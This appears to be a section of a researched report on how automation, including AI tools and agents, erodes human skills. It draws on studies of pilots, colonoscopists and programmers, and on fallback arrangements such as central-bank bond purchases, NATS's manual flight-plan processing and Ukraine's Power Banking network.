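| Staying on course during arrival, flying by hand on basic instruments | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Keeping to an assigned altitude in the same conditions | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Setting the final approach course without the flight computer | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon a landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
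| Flying the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Staying clear of a stall when every airspeed reading was wrong | 15 of 16 pilots |

The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but largely intact, and they could still operate the old radio navigation equipment. Their serious errors came from losing track of where the aircraft was and what they had to do next. Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without a serious error.

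The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that normally warns of such failures. Almost every pilot noticed something was wrong, but they responded less reliably. When one altimeter lagged, only 11 of the 16 pilots compared it with the others in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

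During the ordinary parts of the flight, an experimenter asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds wandered 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5% when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their mental skills depends on whether they follow what the computer is doing. Another possible explanation is that some people concentrate less than others, with or without a computer.

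Nobody had tested these pilots before their years with automation, so the study can't show directly what skills they had lost. Navigation might just be harder than steering. But the results match those of an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. They still controlled the aircraft surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly. Bainbridge expected physical skills to fade too, but on this evidence they fade much less than mental ones.

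Some of the worst results came when the automation was only partly off. After abandoning a landing, pilots who steered by hand but kept the flight director and automatic throttle on missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 of 32 when they did everything themselves. A person who takes over from a machine may therefore do better if all of it stops than if part of it keeps running.

### Sudden handovers in the air and on the road

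In 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, crashed into the Atlantic off Brazil, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes, and their readings no longer agreed. The flight computer rejected the data, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections, as its designers had intended. This was a safe stop in the sense used earlier, and it depended on two copilots to take over while the captain was resting.

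The pilot at the controls of Air France 447 "made rapid and high-amplitude roll control inputs" and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within 10 seconds, according to passages from the official French report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The investigators put this down to surprise and shock. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the copilots did not regain control. By comparison, Bainbridge's plant operators had wanted at least a quarter of an hour to get a feel for a plant that was working normally.

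The copilots in this crash had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. People often cite the crash as an example of lost skill, but the copilots may never have had the skill. The investigators recommended teaching pilots more about the physics of high-altitude flight and, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, preparing crews to work together when something surprises them.

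Casner and colleagues' simulator experiment gives some idea of how often crews cope with this kind of fault, which one crash can't show. It reproduced a similar loss of airspeed readings. Nearly all of the 16 pilots also came close to a stall, but at the first warning 14 lowered the nose, which helps an aircraft recover. However, they knew they were in an experiment, so they were probably less startled than they would have been on a real flight.

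Drivers have a milder version of the problem when a car hands back control. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. But *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about a kilometre.

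These drivers can't have forgotten how to drive during a short session in a simulator. They are delayed because they have to work out what is happening on the road, and practice at driving would not remove that delay. A remote assistant who responds to a stopped robotaxi also has to start by working out what is happening.

Bainbridge's advice therefore depends on how fast things go wrong. If stopping is simple and costs little, the machine should stop automatically. If the process can wait for several minutes, a person can take over. If there is less time than that, thoroughly rehearsed responses can sometimes help a person act soon enough. If the process fails within seconds, the machine has to respond alone, and if no machine can do that reliably, the system should not be built unless the consequences of failure are acceptable.

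### Doctors who look for growths with and without AI

Pilots in a flight simulator show what they can do on one day, whereas hospitals can compare the same people's real work before and after introducing a machine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against cancer.

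Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the centres introduced the AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

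The trial's random dates applied only after the AI arrived, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. The doctors were seeing different patients and may have been working at a different pace, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

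Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, so patients' ages could still have differed between the periods within each group.

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is still less than they had found without AI a few months earlier. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, which would explain why the rates with and without AI were both below the earlier rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had become less attentive and that AI made up for only part of this. The Polish figures fit either explanation. If the second is right, earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI, because they compared it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

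*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2026 paper on AI and human judgment, collects further objections. One is that other measures did not clearly decline, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a change that could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas stayed the same. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a less attentive doctor would probably miss small growths first.

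The drop was also uneven. Five of the 19 doctors were women, and their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for roughly two thirds of that shortfall. Their earlier rate was unusually high, and such rates tend to fall back on their own. In a published reply to letters from other doctors, the researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating".

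A Norwegian trial has since tested the hypothesis and found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors recorded how often they found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) measuring 5 millimetres or more. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

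| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

None of the before-to-after changes was statistically significant. The trial could still have missed a modest loss, because the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a change between a fall of about five percentage points and a rise of about two. The trial also did not count the smallest polyps, which a less careful doctor may miss first.

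Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether when they were last measured. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the computer's marks may search less carefully on days without them, but recover after giving up AI completely. The problem would then be a temporary habit, not a loss of skill.

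A Japanese study counts against this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline. But doctors gain experience over three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, still found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Using AI may make experienced doctors less observant when they work without it, but nobody has yet shown that the effect is real or that it lasts.

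### Skills that people never learn

The pilots and most of these doctors had learned their work before machines began to help them. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, notes that practising again can in principle reverse deskilling. A beginner who has always worked with a machine may never have learned the skill.

In a randomised trial, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

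In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group without it, and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI system's work. They think the group without AI learned this skill by making more mistakes and having to fix them.

What people did with the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

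| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
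| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who handed over the work may already have been struggling. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, also points out that a quiz taken minutes after a task can't show what people will know in the long run. The assistant only answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents that do the work without needing detailed questions.

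A larger set of experiments found a similar effect on simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension. Those who had AI at first and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it, especially if they had used the AI to get direct answers. Such brief use is very unlikely to have erased anyone's arithmetic skills, so the result may have more to do with effort than with skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that these experiments do not establish a lasting loss, and cites another experiment in which people neither lost skill nor learned anything after AI helped them.

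Training with AI can also help people build skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared young doctors who had learned colonoscopy with and without AI. Those who had trained with it did better on quality measures in their later examinations. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences between individuals could explain the result. But this kind of AI only marks where to look on the screen, so the trainee still has to steer the camera and remove any growths. A beginner has little to do when an assistant writes a whole program.

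At first, the more visible problem may be operators forgetting how to take over, but as experienced staff retire, a growing share of operators will never have learned. Suppose a plant has 40 operators, all of whom once ran it by hand, and each year two retire and are replaced by people who have only ever watched the machine. A yearly refresher course leaves 90% of the original operators able to take over, but only 30% of the replacements, because it was designed to remind people of what they once knew. The plant starts with 36 people who can take over. After ten years it has 24, and after twenty it has 12, even though staff numbers and training spending haven't changed.

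An employer could easily overlook this because newcomers, unlike experienced workers, have no earlier results for managers to compare with their current ones. The people best able to judge or teach newcomers are also retiring. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Casner and colleagues similarly warn that their own findings may no longer hold if airlines cut back on teaching pilots to fly by hand in the first place.

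### How much practice keeps a skill

MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes finding the cheapest way to keep people in practice as a decades-old problem. Soldiers have to stay ready for some tasks that may never come up in their careers.

The flying studies suggest that people who have thoroughly learned to control an aircraft need only occasional practice to keep that skill, but that they need much more frequent practice at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and diagnosing faults. American rules roughly follow this pattern. As Casner and colleagues describe them, pilots can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but they lose the right to fly on instruments alone after six months without flying.

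The type of practice matters as well as the amount. Most of the 747 pilots sometimes flew by hand while following the flight director, but Casner and colleagues doubt that this maintains their skill at reading the basic instruments, because the flight director calculates how to steer. Seven of the 16 said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suspect that such training rehearses only a few familiar faults. With so few pilots, the comparison could also have missed a real benefit.

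Bainbridge had expected this difficulty. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for rare failures has to teach general ways of working out what is wrong. A very simple simulator can teach a plant's basic behaviour, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. For some tasks, people may keep what they learn in a single good session for a long time. In anaesthesia, Boet and colleagues (2011) reported that doctors kept complex procedural skills for at least a year after one session on a realistic simulator.

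Another option is to do some of the real work by hand. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and knew of one plant where operators switched to manual at night without permission, unless a manager was there. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that hospitals schedule periods with the AI off and measure doctors' performance with and without it separately. They argued that doctors may reasonably give less attention to a task that a machine does reliably, as long as the hospital preserves the skills it will need when the machine is unavailable or wrong.

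However, the Polish centres were already doing something close to this. The AI was off for almost half of the examinations in the second period, but the detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it, and doctors would need something more, such as feedback on the growths they missed. If a change in patients caused it, the study gives no reason to doubt that such practice works.

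An employer also has to make sure that people practise unaided. In the first trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. In the next trial run, after stricter instructions, about 25% still did.

Pilots might also stay in practice by following the computer's work more closely, but Casner and colleagues are unsure whether people can learn to do this when the computer rarely fails. None of these studies gave similar workers different amounts of practice to find out how little would be enough. An employer choosing between an hour of practice a month and a day a year would have to guess or run that experiment.

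### When nobody does the work any more

Almost all of this evidence comes from partial automation. The 747 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year and still handled parts of many flights. The doctors inspected every bowel themselves, with or without marks on the screen. Both groups practised much of their job every day, even if they lost some of it. When an AI agent does a whole job, the people who used to do it get no daily practice.

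Mengelkoch's experiment comes closest to testing whether people can take over after years away from a task. Its participants stopped flying completely, but only for four months. The market studies don't test this either. Raman and colleagues found that human oil traders kept up their share of trading in volatile periods, but those traders were quoting prices every day. Someone who left the trading pit ten years ago and had to start quoting again during a crash would be out of practice, and would also face new products, new software and faster competitors.

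Full automation could make some handovers easier. People no longer expected to step in within seconds might have hours or days to prepare, as staff would if a hospital lost its scheduling agent for a week. How well they managed would depend on how quickly they could relearn the work. The studies of pilots, doctors and programmers tested people soon after the help had gone and did not measure how fast intensive practice could restore a lost skill. An employer would need to know this to judge whether former staff could be useful by the second day of an outage or only after it had ended.

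## How institutions keep a fallback ready

A former operator who has to relearn the job takes over slowly. Institutions also rely on central banks that buy when nobody else will, staff who can enter data by hand, and competitors that agree to serve each other's customers. Institutions have used all of these in real emergencies, and they differed greatly in how fast they started and how much of the missing work they did.

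### Central banks as emergency buyers

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors sold even US Treasury securities to raise cash, and dealers could not absorb them all. The Federal Reserve began buying securities on a large scale on 13 March. Fleming, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The Federal Reserve’s Market Functioning Purchases*, report that it was soon buying over $100 billion of Treasury and mortgage securities a day.

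On 23 March, the Fed promised to keep buying "in the amounts needed". Liberty Street Economics' *Treasury Market Liquidity and the Federal Reserve during the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that the market stayed illiquid for hours after this announcement, but most measures of liquidity improved from the next day. The Fed bought an average of $72 billion of Treasury securities a day in the two weeks from 19 March, about $720 billion in total. By the end of July, the Fed had bought $1.77 trillion of Treasury securities and $892 billion of mortgage securities, according to Liberty Street Economics.

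Private market makers could not have bought as much as the Fed did, because their capital and their lenders limit how much they can hold, while a central bank creates the money it spends. Fleming and colleagues think the purchases worked, since liquidity improved steadily and the Fed could then buy less. But the Fed took other emergency steps in the same weeks, so it is unclear exactly how much of the recovery came from the purchases.

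The Bank of England spent far less in autumn 2022. On 23 September, the British government announced tax cuts and energy subsidies and raised its planned sales of gilts (UK government bonds) for the year from £131.5 billion to £193.9 billion, according to NIESR (2024). Gilt prices fell sharply. Many pension schemes had invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed to buy more gilts. Falling prices forced these funds to sell gilts, which pushed prices down further, as in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's loss spiral.

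The Independent reported that Bank of England officials worked through the night of 27 September on a plan. The next day the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts in each of 13 daily auctions, or £65 billion in all. The yield on 30-year gilts fell by more than a percentage point that day, according to City A.M.'s *Mini budget market turmoil partly triggered BoE emergency intervention, dep governor says*. For a 30-year bond that pays 5% a year, a fall in yield from 5% to 4% raises the price by about 17%.

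Most of this effect came from the offer itself. The Paypers reported that the Bank had offered to buy up to £40 billion of gilts over the first eight auctions but had bought only about £5 billion. It then raised the limit to £10 billion per auction for the last week, as Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor, told Parliament. The Bank had bought £19.3 billion of gilts by 14 October and had sold them all by mid-January.

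In an earlier letter, Cunliffe wrote that the Bank had never intervened in the gilt market to protect financial stability. It could still prepare to do so in one night, probably because its staff already knew the work. *Thirteen days in October* (Hauser, 2022) recalls that the Bank had bought gilts regularly until December 2021, and that in early September 2022 it was preparing to sell them. It had the people, the systems and the money, and it quickly obtained a government promise to cover any losses. Few institutions that automate a job have staff who still practise it so regularly.

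Even so, one night would have been far too long on 6 May 2010, when share prices fell and recovered within minutes. In a crash that fast, exchanges have to pause trading until a backstop can act. Central banks also buy only certain assets. The central bank did not quote prices in thousands of shares in 2010, and it would need new staff, systems and legal powers to do so.

### Whether a known rescuer makes firms less careful

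Economists object that a firm will prepare less for a crisis if it expects a rescue. Suppose a fund can hold a cash reserve costing £1 million a year. Each year there is a 5% chance of a crisis that would cost the fund £30 million without the reserve. The expected loss is £1.5 million a year, so the reserve is worth having. If the fund's managers think there is a 50% chance that a central bank will step in and prevent the loss, the expected loss falls to £750,000 a year and they drop the reserve. The next crisis is then worse, which makes a rescue more likely.

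The Bank of England tried to limit this problem by announcing an end date for its purchases. On 11 October its governor, Andrew Bailey, told the funds that they had three days left, according to Central Banking's *Gilts debacle exposes financial stability risks*. The Bank also refused to pay whatever price sellers asked, and on some days it bought nothing. NIESR argues that a genuine market maker of last resort helps the market find a new price that balances supply and demand. A fund that has to sell at that price loses money, so it still has some reason to hold a reserve.

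These limits help only if people believe they will be enforced. A newspaper reported that the Bank planned to extend its purchases, which made its deadline harder to enforce. A fund could also reasonably doubt that the Bank would let the market collapse the following Monday.

A stronger reply is to require firms to hold the reserve whether or not they expect a rescue. After 2022, regulators pressed LDI funds to hold more cash and easily sold assets, and to be able to raise money faster. In spring 2026, conflict in the Middle East set off another wave of gilt sales, this time by hedge funds. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that other investors bought the gilts, the market kept working and the LDI funds held up, partly because of the measures taken since 2022.

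The two episodes are only roughly comparable. The hedge funds sold about twice as many gilts by value as pension funds and insurers did before the 2022 rescue, but over a month rather than a week. Long-term interest rates also rose less. Lenders and trading partners demanded about £13 billion in extra margin on interest-rate contracts in 2022, compared with about £0.4 billion in the first days of the 2026 episode. Some of the risk has moved to firms that the LDI measures do not cover. By June 2026, hedge funds had net borrowing of £85 billion secured on gilts, and the Bank warns that a few of them follow similar strategies and could all have to sell at once.

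### When people replaced the flight-plan computer

Air traffic controllers need an accurate plan for every flight. NATS, the company that manages most air traffic over the UK, has a computer system that extracts the UK part of the route from each airline's plan. On 28 August 2023, one of the busiest days of the year, the system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. While searching for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, it confused Deauville in France with Devil's Lake in North Dakota, because both have the code DVL. As a result, the flight seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it.

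NATS's flight planning system shut itself down after an error processing a flight plan, to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. Its backup took over, processed the same plan and shut down too. The sequence took about 20 seconds, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, which protected it against a broken machine, but it failed on the same plan because it ran the same software.

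Staff then entered flight data by hand. The computers typically process 800 flight plans an hour in a busy period, but staff could manage only about 60. NATS had seven terminals for this work, because staff normally used them only to correct the few plans that the computers rejected. Staff concentrated on updating flights already in the air, and NATS limited how many others could take off.

| Local time | Flights allowed per hour | Event |
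|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | no limit | both computer systems stop |
| 11:00 | 360 | first limits take effect |
| 12:30 | 60 | stored flight data about to run out |
| 13:00 | 30 | tightest limit |
| 14:27 | 30 | automatic processing restarts |
| 18:03 | no limit | last limits end |

The review found no safety incident that resulted directly from the failure, and praised the staff for this. The manual fallback worked in that respect, but the failure still disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people. Engineers restored the system within six hours, but by then aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, and some passengers did not get home until the end of the week.

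The repair took so long partly because the people who understood the fault were told last. The engineer with detailed knowledge of the system was at home because it was a public holiday. The engineer first tried to fix the fault remotely, then took an hour and a half to reach the site. The company's design expert was called after more than three hours, and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, after more than four. Frequentis Comsoft estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

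Automatic processing resumed 1 hour and 48 minutes after the first call with the manufacturer. If NATS had called an hour into the failure and the repair had taken just as long, processing would have resumed at about 11:20, before the severe limits began. The manufacturer might have needed longer, because NATS's engineers would not yet have ruled out other causes. But calling earlier would still have cost much less than keeping hundreds of staff in reserve.

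NATS later discovered that the 2018 version of the software had a check that would have sent the strange plan to a person and carried on processing the rest. The manufacturer left the check out when it rewrote the software in 2021. NATS had never known about the check, so nobody noticed that part of the fallback was gone.

### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals usually fall back on paper when criminals lock their computers and demand a ransom. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, to study such attacks on American hospitals. The hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already admitted when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 35% to 41%. If three in 100 such patients would normally die, about four in 100 would die during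 an attack.

Doctors can record a new prescription on a paper chart, but the chart won't show old scans or allergies that are recorded only on the computer. The attacks may also have disabled laboratory equipment and other machines, so these deaths reflect the harm from the whole outage, not just from working on paper.

Patients who go elsewhere can overload other hospitals. In May 2021, an attack forced the hospital group Scripps Health in San Diego to work without its electronic records for weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examines two nearby emergency departments whose computers still worked. Compared with the four weeks before the attack, ambulance arrivals there rose by 35%, the median wait rose from 21 minutes to 31, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor rose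 from 158 to 360. The neighbouring hospitals served as a substitute for Scripps, but they had not been given extra staff to do so.

### Banks that serve each other's customers

Ukraine's banks agreed in advance to act as substitutes for one another. In late 2022, when Russian missile attacks were causing long power cuts, the central bank set up a shared network called Power Banking with all 14 of the country's most important banks. More than 1,000 branches got their own power sources, backup communications, extra cash deliveries and additional staff, according to the National Bank of Ukraine's *NBU-Initiated Joint Banking Network POWER BANKING Has Been Created*.

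In a blackout, these branches offer customers of any bank a short list of urgent services, such as withdrawing cash and sending payments. Keeping the list short makes the scheme practical, because a clerk can pay out cash to another bank's customer without knowing how that bank assesses mortgages. The banks also raise cash machine withdrawal limits for each other's customers.

The Power Banking network added 640 branches in a single month and reached 40% of all branches open outside the war zone, according to the National Bank of Ukraine's *40% of Bank Branches Are Ready to Provide Financial Services to Clients*. By October 2025 it had 2,396 branches. When the northern city of Chernihiv lost power that month, all 33 Power Banking branches there kept working, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *All branches of Power Banking network operate in Chernihiv, Kyiv* (2025). These figures come from the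 central bank, which runs the scheme. They count open branches and don't show how many customers got what they needed.

Generators in branches protect against one kind of failure. Most banking services continued after an attack on the power grid in the same month, but one large bank had trouble because a partner's online systems failed, according to UNN's *Banking system works stably after enemy attack*. In June 2026, state-owned Oschadbank, which has hundreds of branches in the network, warned customers that extreme heat and unstable power might interrupt some services, according to ZN.ua's *Ощадбанк пояснив перебої в роботі сервісів*.

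In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether other countries need something similar in case a cyberattack disables a bank. That would be harder than keeping branches open in a blackout, because if a bank's records are unavailable, a clerk at another bank cannot tell whether a customer has £50 or £5,000. The second bank would need a recent, protected copy of the balances, or an agreement to pay everyone up to a fixed sum and share the losses. If a million customers each drew £100 and 2% of them did not have the money, the banks would share a loss of £2 million.

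Breeden compared these arrangements with deposit insurance, which gives customers access to their money when a bank goes bankrupt. No equivalent exists for a bank that is solvent but cannot operate its computers. The Bank of England raised the possibility of a "stand-in facility" that would provide a minimum level of service. So far this remains a question for firms and regulators, and no such facility is required.

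The NATS failure partly answers Breeden's question about completely separate backup systems. A backup in another building would have shut down just as fast if it ran the same software. NATS uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but it told the review that developing and checking a second version is expensive. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic service that used different backup software for flight plans.

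### Why a kill switch is not a substitute

Breeden also asked whether markets need a kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Such a switch could prevent a lot of damage. In the simulations described earlier, freezing AI investors removed the extra fall that their selling had caused. However, a kill switch would not provide anyone to do the work of the agents it stopped.

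Suppose AI agents supply half of the orders in the order book from the opening section, and a regulator switches them off. An investor who sells 1,000 shares then pushes the price down by 4 cents rather than 2. If the regulator stops all trading instead, the price cannot fall, but a pension fund that has to raise cash by the evening cannot sell anything. Someone has to use the time gained by the shutdown to bring in buyers or lend the fund the money.

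NATS's computers in effect had a kill switch, which kept corrupt data away from controllers but left 740 of every 800 plans with nobody to process them. The switch also made restarting harder. The faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue, so each time engineers reconnected the system, it read the plan and shut down again. An AI agent that returned to the same false message or faulty instruction could fail again in the same way. Whoever controls a kill switch therefore needs a way to find and remove the cause of the shutdown, as well as a rule for switching back on.

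### What a small trained reserve could do

An institution can keep a small reserve of people in practice by giving them a small share of an AI agent's cases. Suppose the agent receives 20,000 cases a month, such as insurance claims, and the institution keeps 50 people ready to take over. If each person needs 10 cases a month to stay in practice, they take 500 cases, or 2.5% of the total, and the agent handles the rest.

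Suppose also that each person can handle 20 cases a day in an emergency, so the group can handle 1,000. In a 30-day month, normal demand is about 667 cases a day, so the reserve could cover all of it. But the emergency that stops the agent may also bring in more cases. If demand triples to 2,000 a day, the reserve can cover only half of it.

| | Cases per day | Share the reserve can handle |
|---|---|---|
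| Normal demand | 667 | all, with a third of its capacity to spare |
| Tripled demand | 2,000 | half |
| Tripled demand, with two days off a week | 2,000 | 36% |

The backlog grows by 1,000 cases a day, so 5,000 cases are waiting after five days of tripled demand. If demand then returns to normal but the agent is still down, the reserve can handle 333 extra cases a day. It needs another 15 days to catch up, or 20 days in total, even if nobody takes a day off.

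The owner can reduce the harm by deciding in advance which cases cannot wait. Ukraine's banks did this by choosing a few urgent services, and NATS's staff did it by updating the flights already in the air. If a quarter of the tripled demand is urgent, the reserve can handle all 500 urgent cases a day and a third of the rest.

Ten cases a month take each person half a day at emergency speed, so practice for all 50 people takes only 25 working days a month. Keeping them available is the expensive part. If they have other jobs in the same company that can wait, the extra cost is small. If they have nothing else to do, the company pays 50 monthly salaries for 25 days of work. The figure of ten cases is a guess, and ten easy cases would not prepare anyone for the hard ones.

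### Who pays, and what happens in quiet years

NATS calculated that a much larger reserve would cost £10.75 million a year. It would need about 200 extra staff, on duty around the clock for the busiest seven months, and could process 80% of what the computers do. The failure of August 2023 cost airlines, passengers and others an estimated £75 million to £100 million. Even if the reserve had prevented all of that loss, it would be worth its cost only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also argued that so much manual typing would introduce dangerous errors. The reviewers agreed that a full reserve was not justified, but told NATS to look for an option between a full reserve and seven terminals.

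NATS itself paid a penalty of about £1.8 million for the failure, while airlines paid about £65 million. The reserve would have to prevent about six such failures a year to save NATS £10.75 million in penalties. A company that cared only about its own costs would not hire the staff, however much they were worth to everyone else. The same imbalance exists when an AI supplier pays only a small refund after its customers lose a day's work.

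Regulators can make the company bear more of the cost of an outage. The Civil Aviation Authority review cites the owners of cables that connect offshore wind farms to the British grid, who can lose up to 10% of their revenue a year for up to five years after a long outage. NATS's maximum penalty for delays was 1.25% of its regulated costs, and the review recommended stronger incentives.

NATS objected that large penalties might discourage it from restricting flights when safety required it. The objection is serious, since a penalty for every stop would also punish stops made for safety. The panel thought NATS's safety culture and legal duties were strong enough to prevent penalties from discouraging necessary restrictions. But it rejected making NATS pay the whole cost of a failure, because that would be out of proportion to the company's revenue and would probably lead to higher charges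 for airlines. A regulator could instead penalise slow repair and poor preparation, but not the decision to stop.

Fallback capacity also tends to shrink when nothing goes wrong, because every budget includes its cost but not its benefit. If a failure has a 5% chance of happening each year, a manager who cuts the reserve and stays for five years has a 77% chance of never seeing one, which would make the cut look like a success. NATS had processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering this fault. It rostered engineers around planned maintenance rather than the number of flights, so the expert was at home on one of the busiest days of the year.

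The knowledge needed to maintain a fallback can also disappear gradually. NATS planned to replace its flight-data systems by 2015, but the date has slipped to 2030. By then, according to the review, the people who know how to maintain the old systems will have retired. Another delay would leave the company dependent on systems that hardly anyone could repair.

### What rehearsals and legal duties have achieved

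Rehearsals are good at revealing weaknesses that go unnoticed on an ordinary day. In August 2023, NATS used a telephone conference to inform airlines and airports of a failure, but the first call began more than three hours after the failure. The conference also could not handle the number of people who needed it. According to the 2024 review, a realistic test would have revealed this capacity problem. An inquiry into a NATS failure in December 2014 had already found that the industry had done too little joint planning, yet the 2024 review still had to recommend regular rehearsals.

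The Bank of England has run an exercise in which banks, funds and insurers said how they would act in a market crisis, then learned what the others would do and responded again. This matters because each firm's plan may be sound on its own but depend on help that the others also want. In the exercise, banks became choosier about lending against gilts just when funds most needed to borrow. The Bank is now exploring changes to that market, though only a real crisis can show whether they solve the problem.

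A test can also be too vague to help. In October 2026, after Russian attacks on data centres, the governor of Ukraine's central bank said banks had suffered little but that their procedures for testing continuity were not always detailed enough (Finance.ua, *Атаки на датацентри показали недоліки у протоколах банків*). He wanted testing to become part of the daily routine. These banks had spent years preparing for attacks, so an institution that has never lost its main system probably has larger gaps.

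Legal duties are more recent. British regulators published rules in 2021 that took effect in March 2022 and gave financial firms until March 2025 to show that they could keep essential services going through a severe disruption. The Bank of England now doubts whether that standard is high enough, because AI can help attackers find weaknesses in software that many firms share. In its worst scenario, suppliers cannot help all their affected customers at once. Frequentis Comsoft needed half an hour to find the fault at NATS. If ten air traffic services had called with the same fault and its experts could help only one at a time, the last would have waited five hours for an answer, a delay that a firm rehearsing alone would not discover.
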